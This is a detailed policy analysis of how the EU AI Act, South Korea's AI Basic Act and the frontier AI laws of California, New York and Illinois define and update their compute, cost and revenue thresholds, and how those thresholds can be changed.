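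The legislature removed the condition and kept the fixed dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | six months after the decision, at latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | twelve months after the decision, at latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

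The case for the conditional start was that it matched the duties to companies' ability to meet them. If the standards had arrived early, the public would have had protection sooner. But companies would have known the date only six or twelve months ahead. The Commission would also have had to judge when the support was good enough, and companies could have disputed a decision that relied on its own guidelines. Companies that help write the standards might have gained by working slowly, although the final dates limited this gain.

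The regulation's preamble does not directly explain why Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. It repeats the Commission's reasons for a delay almost word for word but leaves out the mechanism, and adds that the Commission should have support measures ready in time "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". Both institutions most likely wanted a date that companies could plan around and that the Commission could not influence.

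They gave up little to get it, because the adopted dates are the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. The only loss was the chance of an earlier start, which for the listed uses would have required the Commission to declare the support ready before 2 June 2027. That was far from certain given the delays so far.

The standards could be late again despite the fixed dates. If they are, the Commission cannot postpone the duties by delegated act, because its delegated powers don't cover the start dates. The 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by about the end of March 2027 to move the December start date in time.

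### Lighter duties for regulated products

The amendment also moved machinery, such as factory robots, out of most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The legislature narrowed the definition of a safety component as well. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

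For other products, including medical devices, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection. Each act must specify the systems and requirements affected and the extent of the limits. Medical device law, for example, already requires manufacturers to manage risks. If the Commission found those rules as protective as the AI Act's, it could exempt medical devices from some or all of the AI Act's risk management requirements. It would still have to keep the requirements on training data unless device law protected people equally well against biased data.

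This power has a deadline, unlike the power to update the compute threshold. If the Commission missed the deadline, a member state could sue, much as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals. If the Commission adopted an act on the last day, Parliament and the Council would have up to six months to object. If they took the full six months, companies would have another six before the product duties begin.

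It is unclear how many requirements the Commission will find to limit. The regulation's preamble says the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, because the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. If that is right, few requirements will qualify for limits. But the Commission has a deadline for reducing duties on products and none for adding uses to Annex III, so officials with limited time have a reason to work on the reductions first.

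### Reopening a law before it applied

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. The Commission had proposed it the previous November, so for eight months companies had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed. A company that had hired staff and rewritten its documentation was at a disadvantage to a competitor that had waited. The postponement also makes the next deadline less credible. Companies that expect another delay may wait again, and if enough of them are unprepared in 2027, they will have a stronger case for delaying the duties again.

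Starting on time would also have caused problems. Companies would have had to guess what the Act required, and some would have paid to redo their compliance work once the standards appeared, which is the retrofitting cost in Kotowski and colleagues' model. National authorities could have interpreted the same duty differently, and some were not yet in place. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the delay.

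The Commission did not compare these costs. It estimated that its whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, but it did no impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth comparing. The conditional start it proposed and the fixed start the legislature chose were two such options.

The delay also has a lasting effect on the people these systems assess. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but others have no deadline. Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore adds 16 months' worth of systems that may never have to comply. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

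Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead criticises the Act as too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly give the EU more time. On this view, companies will face almost the same burden at a later date.

On balance, postponing was better than starting without standards, because most of the work companies had done will still count in 2027, whereas work based on a wrong guess about the standards might not. The objection is stronger against how the EU postponed. The Act depended on standards that did not yet exist, so in 2024 the legislature could have made the start conditional on them and set a final date. Companies would have known from the beginning that the date could move, and by how much. By late 2025 a fixed date was the better choice, because companies could no longer count on the original deadline and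 needed a reliable one.

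## South Korea's statute, which leaves the number to a decree

The EU had to pass a new regulation to change dates set in the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves much more to the government, including the training compute threshold for its safety duties. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

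Article 32 uses cumulative training compute as the measure and leaves the level to a presidential decree, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. A company whose system exceeds that level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a risk management system that detects and responds to safety accidents. It must also send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

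President Lee Jae-myung signed the decree on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026), the day before the Act took effect. Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds two conditions, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The system must use cutting-edge AI technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. A system must meet all three conditions to count as "high-performance AI", a term the decree introduced, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

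Under the extra conditions, an outclassed model should drop out of the Korean tier automatically because its technology is no longer cutting-edge, whereas in the EU its developer or the Commission has to act. But the conditions also leave developers less certain whether a model will be covered, since they can calculate its compute before training but can't know whether officials will consider its effects widespread. The conditions can exempt a model above 10^26 operations, but they can't add an efficient one below it.

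Article 32 mentions only compute, but the Korean government used its power to set the threshold by decree to add conditions unrelated to compute. US officials thought a similar power over the supercomputer threshold let them change only the number. Developers benefit from the Korean government's reading, so they have little reason to challenge it in court.

The ministry can add further detail in notices and guidelines, which don't need the cabinet's approval. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combined the compute figure with risk-based criteria and set out how companies should assess risks and manage incidents.

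| Layer | Who adopts it | Large models | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | training compute as the measure, and the duties | ten areas, and the duties |
| Decree | president, after the cabinet | 10^26 operations and two other conditions | any further areas |
| Notices and guidelines | minister | how to assess and report risks | how to decide whether a system qualifies |

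### Changing the figure

To change the decree, the ministry publishes a draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days. The cabinet then considers it and the president signs it. The National Assembly receives the draft and can tell the government that the draft departs from the statute, but cannot veto it.

The first revision of the decree took two months from publication to its planned start. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the ministry published it on 21 May 2026, to take effect on 21 July. The government approved it on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about 30% in two months, far less than they would in the six months that an EU delegated act can take.

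The original decree took longer. The ministry released a draft in September 2025, more than seven months after the Act's promulgation, and accepted comments until 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The ministry then kept the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. In *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, Yoo (2026) complained that the government had not released key decrees and guidelines in advance.

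Amending the Act is slower, partly because an amendment may need a new decree as well. According to Shin & Kim, the Assembly passed an amendment on 30 December 2025. Some provisions took effect on 22 January 2026, but those that needed further detail had to wait for the revised decree in July, almost seven months after the vote, not counting the bill's earlier time in the Assembly. Members introduced nine more bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. On 7 August, seven were with a committee and two were open for public comment.

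### The high-impact list

The Act treats sensitive uses similarly, but supplies a starting list. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in any of ten areas. These include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, student assessment, and decisions about people's rights such as hiring and lending. Under an eleventh item, a presidential decree can add any other area with a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights.

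Unlike the European Commission, the Korean government can add a whole area to its list by decree. It could therefore add companion chatbots, which fit none of the EU's areas, if it found that they had a significant impact on their users' safety. It can also raise or lower the compute figure, but it has no formal power to remove any of the ten areas in the statute.

The government has narrowed the high-impact category by interpretation. It describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems that make decisions without human intervention, and in January 2026 it said that no domestic service qualified, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Self-driving vehicles with no human ready to take over might qualify later. The statute's wording on hiring and lending doesn't mention full automation, but on the government's reading, a bank could probably stay outside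 the category by having an employee approve each decision its lending system makes.

Companies must assess their own systems before offering them, and can ask the minister to confirm the result. A company with a high-impact system must plan for risks, be able to explain the system's results, protect users, assign people to supervise it, and keep records for five years. Before the decree was final, CCIA (2025) objected to the procedure for setting the category's scope and asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build services on their models. In November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear who had which duties (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

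One of the summer's bills would add AI that assigns jobs and tasks to workers or manages personnel. The government could probably make the same addition by decree under the eleventh item. MLex's summary of the July revision doesn't mention one.

### Which models meet the test

The government said in September 2025 that no model anywhere had reached 10^26 operations but that it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. In January 2026, the government said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria.

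Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok 3 at about 10^26 operations and Grok 4 well above it, contradict the September statement. The January statement is easier to defend because it concerned all three conditions, and officials may have thought that neither model was cutting-edge or had a wide enough effect on fundamental rights. But Grok 4 was only six months old, which makes it harder to argue that it was not cutting-edge. The ministry may instead have counted only models whose developers had published their compute, and few developers do.

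The ministry doesn't appear to have published a new count or a review of the figure since then. The July revision of the decree could have changed the threshold, but the reported changes concern public procurement, support for start-ups, and groups who have difficulty using AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), published in August, still gives the threshold as 10^26.

Korean developers are unlikely to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations with the chips the government gives them. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that each company in the national foundation-model programme was receiving 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발*. Bae thought that about 10,000 would be enough to match Mythos, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. A B200 can perform about 2.25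 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 753 chips would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 would take a little over four months.

For now, the threshold mainly concerns foreign companies. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who submits their safety results, if they exceed any of three other thresholds in the decree: annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million), annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or a daily average of one million Korean users. If Bae gets the larger supply of chips, Korean models could cross the compute threshold too. The ministry that supports their developers would draft any change to that threshold.

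### Minimum regulation

The government presents the narrow tier as deliberate. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes that the ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation". The ministry took the 10^26 figure from US policy, citing a national security memorandum. Months before the ministry published its draft, however, President Trump had revoked the executive order that introduced the figure. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

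The same reasoning led to a grace period of at least a year. During this time, the ministry will normally investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines only in serious cases, such as a death or a human rights violation. It said it wanted to limit confusion and give companies time to prepare, and it set up a help desk to advise them. Kim acknowledged that smaller companies were worried. The ministry also planned to use the period to collect feedback, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

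Companies' duties have applied since January 2026, and only enforcement is on hold. The ministry delayed enforcement through an announcement and can extend the delay the same way, depending on international standards and market conditions. This is faster than amending a law, as the EU had to do, but companies can't be sure when enforcement will start, and companies that comply now bear costs that others can put off.

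### Too little effect or too much discretion

Critics disagree about whether the Act does too little or gives the government too much freedom. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, takes the first view, which is supported by the government's count that both the high-performance and high-impact categories were empty when the Act took effect. The sanctions are also weak. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial amount for any company able to train a model with 10^26 operations.

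The government answers that the Act is a starting point. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," Kim said, but because the country needed a foundation. An empty tier places almost no burden on companies, and its duties will already be in place when the first model qualifies. This is a reasonable defence if someone notices when that happens. A developer that believes it is outside the tier submits no results, and the ministry has mostly suspended investigations until at least January 2027, so for now it has to rely largely on what developers publish. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the ministry has already missed models above the compute figure.

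The opposite worry is that the government could make the law much broader without a vote. In about two months it could lower the figure to the EU's 10^25 and drop the other two conditions, which would bring dozens of models into the tier. Companies might object for the reasons given in ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), which calls compute thresholds blunt and criticises the Act for broad definitions and for regulating companies' paperwork more than their systems' performance.

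The government's power to change the figure has some limits. Korea's constitution allows a decree to settle only matters that a statute has delegated within a specific scope, and courts can refuse to apply a decree that goes further. The Act also fixes the duties, so the government can change which developers have them but can't create new ones for the tier. If the Assembly dislikes a new figure, it can write its own into the Act. These limits are weaker than they look, because a court would have little to compare a new figure with. Article 32 sets no range for the figure and doesn't specify whether it should follow the largest models or a fixed level of danger.

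So far the government has used its discretion only to narrow the law. It added two conditions to the compute test, interpreted the high-impact category to cover only full automation, and suspended most enforcement. This record better supports the objection that the government can leave a tier with no systems in it without a vote, and that a ministry that also promotes the industry has a reason to do so.

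A bill that ten members introduced in August 2026 would let the state designate models for stricter supervision, regardless of compute, if they pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Officials could then act on an efficient model that is good at hacking, which the current test doesn't cover if the model is below 10^26 operations or its effect on fundamental rights is unclear. The timing would suit the government's plans, because in November the presidential AI strategy council decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, except in defence and security (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The Assembly could use the same amendment to state the purpose of the compute threshold and require a yearly public review, while leaving the number to the decree.

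## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Only the California Legislature can change the compute threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. South Korea's government, by contrast, can change its threshold in about two months by amending a decree. In August 2024 the California Legislature passed a more flexible bill, SB 1047, which would have required a state agency to reset the threshold every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's definition, so all three legislatures would have to amend their laws to change the definition and keep it the same in each state.

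### How California's test changed

The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained above that threshold in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the drafters added this performance test to keep the bill from going out of date as training methods improved.

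The performance test fixed a level of capability, so the compute needed to enter the tier would have fallen every year. The best guess of Anson Ho at Epoch AI is a tenfold fall each year, which would bring the requirement down to 10^22 operations by 2028. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second rents for $1.44 an hour, 10^18 operations cost about $1 and a run of 10^22 costs about $10,000. Even at the low end of Ho's range, where the requirement only halves each year, a $6 million run would have been enough in 2028. The test was meant for the largest developers, but in time it would have covered small start-ups and perhaps university laboratories.

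After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force.

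Two papers from the Institute for Law & AI disagree about whether SB 1047 let the agency update the bill's compute thresholds. *Legal Considerations* describes the agency's power to set new figures, but Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, wrote that updating was "notably absent from the final draft of SB 1047", apart from an adjustment for inflation. *Legal Considerations* is right, because the bill's text states that every year the agency "shall issue regulations to update both of the following thresholds", meaning the compute figures for initial training and for fine-tuning. A note on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech gives the same reading. Arnold and Bernardo may have been thinking of the dollar amounts, which the bill adjusted only for inflation.

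The agency could have narrowed the tier by raising its compute figure, but it could hardly have widened the tier by lowering it, because it could not change the $100 million cost floor. At $1 for 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25, a run of that size would have cost $10 million and stayed exempt. If the price of computing had halved, $100 million would have bought 2 × 10^26 operations, and the cost floor would have replaced the compute figure as the real threshold.

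The cost floor fits poorly with the bill's aim for these updates, which was to cover models that "pose significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. As training became more efficient, cheaper models would have become capable of such harms, giving the agency good reason to lower the figure. The floor would have prevented the agency from doing so, even with the approval of the nine-member Board of Frontier Models that the bill created to check its work.

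In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also leaves out smaller specialised models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it has no performance test or cost floor.

Like South Korea's Act, an earlier version of SB 53 left part of its scope to an official, letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), the Legislature removed this power to address opponents' concerns and instead required an annual report to the Legislature.

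### One model under three tests

Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations for $30 million, and the model outperforms every model released in 2024. The table shows how each version of California's test would classify it. The last column assumes the company instead used the same compute to fine-tune a larger model that the law already covered.

| Test | Trained from scratch | Made by fine-tuning a larger covered model |
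|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | covered | covered |
| SB 1047, final version | not covered | covered |
| SB 53 | not covered | covered if the company also trained the larger model |

The May 2024 test required a comparison with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Grok 3, the first such model known to Epoch AI, came out in February 2025, so a regulator would have had to estimate the performance of a hypothetical 2024 model trained with that much compute. In this example, the answer is fairly clear, because even if efficiency only doubles each year, 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 achieve what took 1.2 × 10^26 in 2024.

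Under the final version of SB 1047, the new model would have fallen below both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the cost threshold of $100 million. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would still have exempted the model. If the company had instead spent the $30 million on fine-tuning a covered model, that work would have met both fine-tuning thresholds.

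SB 53 adds up the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other major changes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, shows that a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to another firm's frontier model therefore seems not to be covered, although the resulting model may count as a frontier model. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered that company.

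The model trained from scratch is the hardest case for California. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk because its training used more than 10^25 operations, but no California official can bring it into the state's tier, however dangerous it turns out to be.

### Who can act under SB 53

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must assess "recent evidence and developments relevant to the purposes of this chapter", recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and submit a report to the Legislature. Neither the department nor the governor can change a definition, and the Legislature doesn't have to respond.

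The department's remit is nevertheless broader than the one SB 1047 would have given its agency, which could have issued binding figures only for compute. The Department of Technology can recommend any change to the three definitions, including a different measure, but its recommendations are not binding. California has never enacted a law that lets an agency make such broad changes itself.

SB 53 also states what each definition is for, so the purpose of its threshold is clearer than in South Korea or the EU. The department should aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The Legislature acknowledged the drawback of that choice in the bill's findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic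 risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed" in that case.

Other instructions favour keeping compute as the measure. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria and at least reasonably on the third, whereas a test of a finished model's capabilities fails the first. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

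The California Department of Technology's web page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited comments until 1 June 2026. California's official register of reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed in a copy made in August 2026, but the first was not due until January 2027.

If the Legislature acts on the first report as quickly as it passed SB 53, a new definition will take effect in January 2028. SB 53's author introduced it in January 2025, Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect the following January. By January 2028 the public comments will be 19 months old. By Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen almost fortyfold over those 19 months. A two-thirds vote of the Legislature can make a law take effect immediately, but the department can't require one.

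*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, presents the annual review as a sign that the law "is designed to evolve". That is too generous, because the review can produce only a recommendation, not an amendment. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* more cautiously argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

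The Legislature did delegate one decision in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal system for reporting safety incidents in place of California's if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. If those requirements later become weaker, the office must withdraw its permission. The Legislature could have delegated the compute threshold with similar conditions, letting the department change the threshold but specifying when the department must change it back.

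### What the experts recommended

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of frontier AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the study, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the policy's purpose. It describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (for example, its number of employees), the resources used to develop the model (including training compute), the model's properties (such as its score on a test of hacking ability) and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

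The measure that best fits a policy's aim isn't always practical. A law that requires precautions during training can't depend on the number of users, because developers don't know that number until after release. Bommasani and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to check the measurement. Research they cite on an earlier AI policy in New York suggests that companies left to decide whether a law covers them may conclude that it doesn't. SB 53 carries some of this risk because developers calculate their own compute.

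Bommasani and colleagues recommend against basing thresholds on compute alone, and suggest that compute may work best as an easy first filter. They also warn against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built influential models, and OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by number of employees, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Whatever threshold lawmakers choose, Bommasani and colleagues want them to provide a way to change both the number and the measure.

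Arnold and Bernardo commented on a draft of the report in April 2025. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and predicted that legislators would leave it out unless someone pressed for it. They identified three barriers and suggested ways to deal with each. The table compares their suggestions with SB 53.

| Barrier | Suggested safeguards | What SB 53 contains |
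|---|---|---|
| Companies can't plan for sudden changes | regular reviews, a set procedure and advance notice | a yearly review with public input |
| An agency might extend the law too far | a clause stating its purpose and limiting changes | a stated aim for each definition |
| An agency might lack staff or knowledge | a competent agency with data, experts and resources | a named department, but no expert panel |

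The Legislature adopted much of what would have made delegation safer, but it did not delegate the power to change the law's scope. Its main remaining reason may have been political, because the companies that opposed the bill had little to gain from letting a regulator widen that scope.

A purpose clause is the most useful of these safeguards. Arnold and Bernardo's example would let an agency cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a particular harm. This would stop an agency from using a law about catastrophic risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. The "or" would still let the agency raise the threshold to follow the largest models or lower it to catch efficient dangerous ones. Companies would have a firmer limit if the law also capped each change. For instance, it could let the agency multiply or divide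 the threshold by at most five in a year and leave larger changes to the Legislature.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest letting a regulator exempt a model from some duties if it has caused no problems after months of use, or if people have largely stopped using it. SB 53 has no such procedure and no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model below the threshold, so its compute figure alone determines which models it covers.

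*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's policy for years. It describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and relying on public bodies to check it. This approach is meant to help legislators avoid acting too early, with little evidence, or too late. But it produces evidence only about the companies it covers. If efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations become the main danger, the state will lack evidence about the part of the industry where it most needs to change the law.

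### The same number in three states

According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's SB 53 by including a $100 million cost floor and covering distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. New York amended the act in March 2026 to remove both provisions and adopt California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill have the same definition.

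New York's removal of the cost floor will bring more models under the law as computing gets cheaper, but dropping distilled models excludes some that may be nearly as capable as the frontier models used to train them. For example, a company that uses 3 × 10^25 operations to distil a frontier model now falls below New York's threshold. California's rule for adding up compute probably doesn't cover distillation, because it counts changes to an existing model, whereas distillation usually trains a separate one.

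Because the three states share a definition, developers don't have to calculate their compute in three different ways, and they can't avoid the definition by moving from one of these states to another. The states can also compare the reports they receive, since all three should be collecting them from the same companies. New York changed its definition before its law took effect, so no developer had to use the earlier one.

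States that share a threshold may still classify the same model differently, because they may count compute differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include the compute it uses to generate artificial training data, or count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the data. The model is in the tier if a state counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but outside it if a state counts only the training.

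Changing a number in three states' laws is also harder than changing it in one. Suppose each legislature has a 50% chance of passing an update in any given year, independently of the others. A single state would then take two years on average. With three states, the first would act after an average of about 1.1 years and the last after about 3.1, so their definitions would differ for roughly two years. In practice the states would probably influence one another, as New York's amendments show, which could shorten the gap or lead the other two to wait for California.

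Any one of the three legislatures can tighten the combined requirements on a developer that operates nationwide, but relaxing them takes all three. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would leave California's tier, but its developer would still have to meet the requirements in New York and Illinois. The developer would save little until the last state acted. If California lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, a developer with a model just above that figure would have to comply at once.

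The best threshold may also depend on the duties a state attaches to it. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California's Legislature removed audits from SB 53 before passing it. An unnecessary audit costs a company more than publishing an unnecessary web page, so Illinois has a stronger reason to exclude harmless models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, supports starting with disclosure because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The same argument applies to the compute threshold, which is also a detailed rule.

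### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 also classifies frontier developers by revenue. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Legislature raised this figure from $100 million while considering the bill. The test counts affiliates' revenue so that a company can't avoid the heavier duties by splitting itself into smaller ones.

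| | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new frontier model | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | no | yes |
| Report assessments of risks from internal use | no | yes |
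| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

SB 53 requires a smaller frontier developer to publish a model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but not to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The law's civil penalties don't apply if the developer fails to report an incident, but the developer can't lawfully retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers.

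Revenue is an imperfect measure of a developer's resources because it can arrive long after the money for training. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and releases it that November. The start-up earns $50 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028, more than a year after the release, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

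### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would center frontier AI law on the company rather than the model. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A start-up that spent enough could be covered before it sold anything, while a retailer with huge revenue but a small AI project would not be.

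They also argue that compute has become harder to interpret. They point out that OpenAI's next leap in performance after GPT-4 came in September 2024 from reasoning models rather than a much larger training run. SB 1047 might have covered the full-sized o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered the smaller o1-mini, even though o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A threshold for developers would have covered both models without anyone having to measure their compute.

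Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as a system more capable than a single large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which often face rules based on their size because a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Pharmaceutical companies, by contrast, seek approval for individual drugs, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

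They also object to thresholds based directly on dangerous capabilities, since a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for them. This is a significant problem for capabilities such as deception or those related to biological weapons, because finding them only brings the developer extra duties. It is less of a problem for SB 1047's original performance test, because companies have commercial reasons to publish their scores on general benchmarks.

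A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that courts could handle this, as they already do in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They are more concerned that, if dangerous capabilities spread widely, a law aimed at the largest developers would miss many smaller companies that had them. They argue that the largest developers would still need special regulation and that society should invest in defences against misuse, but they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

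The California expert report gives the same problem more weight, citing DeepSeek as one reason for advising against general measures of developer size. A spending threshold would solve only the separate problem of large companies with little involvement in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's position is closer to the report's than it appears, because they would let other laws deal with models behind the frontier. But none of the three states' frontier laws deals with those models.

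SB 53 combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. A company must exceed both to face the heavier duties, some of which concern its internal governance and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar combination as a sensible intermediate step. However, a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if that model is better at hacking than its frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal would let a regulator examine everything the company does.

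### How the revenue threshold ages

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a threshold for developers to need fewer changes than one for models, because companies change more slowly than the technology. They are probably right about over-inclusion. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million figure for inflation, but at 3% inflation the figure would lose only about a quarter of its value in ten years. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a fixed compute threshold falls by the same proportion relative to them in about ten weeks.

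More companies will still pass $500 million as the industry grows. A company that earns $20 million and triples its revenue each year would pass it in about three years. But this threshold is meant to identify developers with enough resources to comply, and a company with $500 million in revenue can generally afford to write a safety framework. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, even though their resources may not have grown.

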